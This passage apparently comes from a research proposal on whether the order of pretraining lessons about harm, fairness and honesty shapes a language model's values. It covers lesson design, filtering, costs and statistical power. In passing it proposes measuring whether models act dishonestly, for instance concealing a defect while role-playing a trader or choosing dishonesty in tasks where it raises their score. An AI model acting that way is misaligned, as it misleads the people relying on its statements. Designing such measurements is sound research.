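Every run ends with a mixed phase that covers all three norms in identical batches. Without it, a model that learned about honesty last might seem the most honest only because those lessons were the most recent. The researchers would test each model before and after this phase. For the no-norms models, the first test shows how a model behaves without any lessons, and the second shows what late, mixed lessons achieve on their own. The learning rate should stay constant during the blocks and fall only in the mixed phase, so that no norm gets larger updates than another.

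A run of 5 billion tokens could be split into four phases of 1.25 billion, each teaching one norm. If lessons made up a tenth of the text, each phase would contain 125 million tokens about its norm. A developer would probably keep returning to earlier lessons, but order is most likely to matter if each norm is taught only in its own phase.

The lessons also have to be alike in everything except the norm. When Elgaar and Amiri sorted text by word frequency, the model read more computer code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late. To avoid this kind of mismatch, researchers could write lessons in sets of three, with the same characters, setting, length and vocabulary. In one set, two children might find a jar of marbles. In the first version one child throws a marble at the other, in the second she keeps most of the marbles, and in the third she falsely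 says the jar is empty. The lies should hurt nobody and the unfair shares should leave nobody hungry, or the lessons on honesty and fairness will also be lessons on harm.

### Keeping the norms out of the other text

Ordinary web text would spoil this experiment because it contains all three norms from the start. Models can distinguish moral words early in pretraining, and Yu and colleagues found all five moral foundations in models that had only been pretrained. A model that started from such a checkpoint and was then trained on text about harm first would already have learned a good deal about fairness and lying.

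One remedy is to filter the text, and Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) show in *LittleLearner* that strict filtering is possible at a useful scale. They reduced a collection of educational web pages to 88 billion tokens of elementary school material and trained a model with 5 billion parameters on it. They first removed documents with too many words that people learn after the age of 12. They then used cheap classifiers trained on examples labelled by a language model, because using the language model to label everything would have cost about $46 million. On one independent test, the filter let through 2.5% of passages above the intended level, though few of these contained advanced ideas. On another, it removed about 65% of suitable passages.

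Norms would be harder to filter than algebra, since a story can show someone lying without using any moral words. If a tenth of 100 billion tokens touched on one of the three norms and a filter missed 2.5% of that text, 250 million tokens would get through, twice the size of a block of lessons. Using elementary school text wouldn't help, because children's stories are full of sharing and telling the truth. Heavy filtering might also leave a model unable to follow stories about people, so the researchers would need to test its comprehension before testing its values.

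The other remedy is to invent norms that no web page contains. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reading the Room* with 48 "silly norms", such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. A newcomer model had to work out the norm from the behavior of other language models, which refused to share their reasoning with it until it complied. Because the norms were new, any success had to come from learning. The newcomers that followed a norm best also tended to copy irrelevant habits the researchers had given the other models. These newcomers learned from examples in their prompts, not through training, but the result is a reason to include irrelevant habits in the lessons and check whether the trained models treat them as rules.

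Invented norms, such as replacing one word with another, are more like school dress codes than moral rules against hitting, so they can't show whether learning about harm prepares a model to learn about fairness. They can still show whether the experiment can detect a prerequisite, because the researchers can build one in. Suppose the first rule says that anyone who opens a grey box becomes a "tarn" for a day, and the second says that tarns must drink last. A model can't apply the second rule without knowing who is a tarn. If teaching the first rule first doesn't speed up learning of the second, the experiment is unlikely to find a subtler dependence between harm and fairness.

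### What to measure

To test judgement, the researchers would ask the model to choose the better of two actions in situations unlike those in the lessons. If the lessons were set in homes and schools, the tests could be set on farms or ships. The wrong answer has to be tempting. In their constitution test, Minder and colleagues gave each wrong answer a plausible ethical justification, kept the options within 20% of each other in length and removed phrases that gave the violation away. Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely, so the researchers should compare the probabilities that a model assigns to each option.

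To test conduct, the same cases would have the model play the person who gains by breaking the norm. A model might judge that a trader should reveal a crack in a jar, but sell the jar without mentioning the crack when it plays the trader. Comparing the two answers to each case would show whether order affects what a model does or only what it approves of. Role-play is still a weak test of conduct, so larger models could be given real tasks in which honesty lowers their score.

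Questions that put two norms in conflict may be the most sensitive measure. If every model answers 98% of simple questions correctly, their scores can barely differ, whatever the order of the lessons. That limit doesn't apply when a model must choose between a painful truth and a comforting lie, or between equal shares and giving a sick person more. These questions need no agreed right answer. The researchers would count how often the models favor each norm and see whether that changes with the order of the lessons.

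To test durability, they would fine-tune every model on unrelated material and repeat all the tests. They should use both computer code and everyday conversation, because conversation weakened compassion for animals far more in Seawell and colleagues' study. They should also fine-tune each model more than once on each kind of material. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning. Three repeats on each kind of material would add 144 short runs. A lower score may also mean that a model has forgotten how to take the test. After training on chemistry, Minder and colleagues' models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to supply the start of the answer.

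### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Before the mixed phase | After the mixed phase and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood order is best | Harm, fairness, honesty beats the other five orders overall | It keeps its lead |
| Recency | Each norm does best when taught last | The advantage shrinks or disappears |
| No effect of order | All six orders do about equally well | They still do about equally well |
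| Fairness requires harm | Fairness does better, or improves faster, when harm comes first | The gap may last or close |

The childhood order might work best because understanding fairness requires understanding harm, but then other orders that teach harm before fairness should also work well. If only the exact childhood order worked well, a single prerequisite couldn't explain the result.

Simply comparing all the orders that teach harm before fairness with all those that don't would be misleading. Fairness comes later on average in the first group, so recency alone could raise its score. The cleanest comparison keeps fairness in the middle:

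- harm, fairness, honesty
- honesty, fairness, harm

The researchers should test fairness right after the fairness block and before the mixed phase, when both models have read the same number of lessons. A higher score in the first order would suggest that learning about harm prepares a model for fairness better than learning about honesty does. To find out whether harm lessons are better than no lessons, the researchers would need three extra runs with neutral text before the fairness block.

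The experiment should also test the reverse by teaching harm in the middle, with fairness before it in one order and after it in the other. If harm is a prerequisite for fairness, learning about harm first should help a model learn fairness much more than learning fairness first helps it learn about harm.

### What it would cost

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is:

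operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take about 1.0 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 700 hours. This estimate is realistic, since Minder and colleagues used 790 GPU-hours to train a model of this size on the same number of tokens.

The researchers could save most of this by training a model once, then branching all eight conditions from the same checkpoint. Each branch of 5 billion tokens needs about 35 GPU-hours. For real norms, they would first have to train new models on filtered text, preferably three, so that each seed starts from a different pretraining run.

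| Version | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| All 24 runs from the first token | About 17,000 |
| Three new filtered models, then 24 branches | About 3,000 |
| Invented norms, 24 branches from existing models | About 850 |

These figures exclude writing and filtering the text, testing, and the later fine-tuning. Branching also puts every lesson late in training, so it tests the sequence of norms but could miss an effect that exists only while a model is first learning language. It still makes sense to start with the cheaper versions, because they could reveal badly written lessons or tests before anyone pays for the full experiment.

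### How small an effect it could detect

With 1,000 two-choice questions and a score near 50%, the standard error for one run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. This includes only the sampling error from the choice of questions. Runs of the same recipe also differ because of their random seeds, and estimates of that difference vary widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error, which would be about 3.2 points here. Five pretraining runs in *ReScraper* (2026) had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on a combined benchmark score.

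The table shows roughly how large an observed difference must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level, with noise estimated from the spread within all eight conditions.

| Comparison | If seeds vary by 0.4 points | If seeds vary by 3.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One order against another | 2.8 points | 6.1 points |
| The same norm taught first or last | 2.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Childhood order against the other five | 2.2 points | 4.7 points |

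These thresholds are somewhat cautious, because all the models answer the same questions, so part of the sampling error cancels out. But a true effect would have to be about 40% larger than the threshold for the experiment to detect it four times out of five. When Bhandari and colleagues taught pairs of values, the apparent recency effect averaged about 1.3 points, which this experiment would probably miss.

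If results vary a lot between seeds, more questions won't help much. Using 4,000 questions would lower the 6.1-point threshold only to about 5.6, while doubling the number of runs would lower it to about 4.2.

Three seeds are also few enough for one bad run to distort a result. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes. Most behaved consistently, but two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden loss spikes and unusual accuracy. If one run in 25 went wrong like this, there would be a 62% chance of at least one bad run among 24 independent runs. The researchers should decide how to identify such runs before they look at any results about values.

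The invented norms could be tested on more seeds by using the ten models with 410 million parameters in the same collection. Branching all eight conditions from each model would take 80 runs, but under 700 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. This would lower the 6.1-point threshold to about 3.2.

The researchers should also choose their main comparisons in advance. Six orders make 15 pairs, and each pair has a 5% chance of looking significant even if order has no effect.

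### What a null result at small scale would show

A null result would mean little unless the lessons had worked. If the shuffled models did no better than the no-norms models before the mixed phase, the lessons had too little effect for their order to matter. A null result for harm and fairness would also be much more convincing if the same experiment had detected the dependence built into the invented norms about tarns.

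If the experiment found no clear difference between the orders, it would only rule out effects above a certain size. For example, if the childhood order scored 1 point higher than the others, with a margin of error of 4 points, it could really be anywhere from 3 points worse to 5 points better. That would be good evidence against a large benefit in models of this size, but not against a small benefit.

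It would be harder to draw conclusions about larger models. Starting value lessons early helped a little in Minder and colleagues' smaller experiment and much more in the larger one, whereas most of the benefits of Elgaar and Amiri's curricula faded as models grew. A small model may also be unable to follow what a character believes, in which case no earlier lesson about harm would help it recognize lies. Repeating the branching experiment at 3 billion parameters, starting from three filtered models trained on 500 billion tokens each, would take about 20,000 GPU-hours. A null result at both sizes would be considerably stronger evidence than a null result at only one.

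### What studies of children could add

Researchers can test a supposed prerequisite in children by teaching it and seeing whether the later behavior improves. Nadia Chernyak, Paul Harris and Sara Cordes did this for fairness, according to a 2022 news release from UC Irvine. In their first study, of 97 children aged 3 to 5, counting skill predicted fair sharing of stickers better than working memory or self-control did. A short counting exercise with animal cards improved sharing among children who had not yet mastered counting.

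A second study, of 219 children, again found that counting prompts improved sharing. But this time the researchers also encouraged the children to count the stickers during the final sharing task, so some of the improvement may have come from the reminder rather than from a new ability.

*Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers* reports that prompting self-control can increase sharing too. Counting and self-control are both general abilities, so neither result suggests that fairness requires an earlier norm. They do suggest that the model experiment should also test general abilities, because a model that can't count reliably may divide things unequally even if it has learned to value fairness.

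A more relevant study would randomly assign 4-year-olds to lessons about harm, lessons about fairness or neutral stories, then measure how they judge and behave on both norms. If the harm lessons improved results on fairness but the fairness lessons did not improve results on harm, that would be direct evidence that learning about fairness depends on learning about harm. The study would need about 64 children per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. That is 192 children in all, fewer than in the second counting study.

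Such a result would make it more worthwhile to test whether models learn about harm before fairness, but it couldn't replace that test. Li, Zeller and colleagues' model was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, although schools teach single-digit division first because multi-digit division depends on it.
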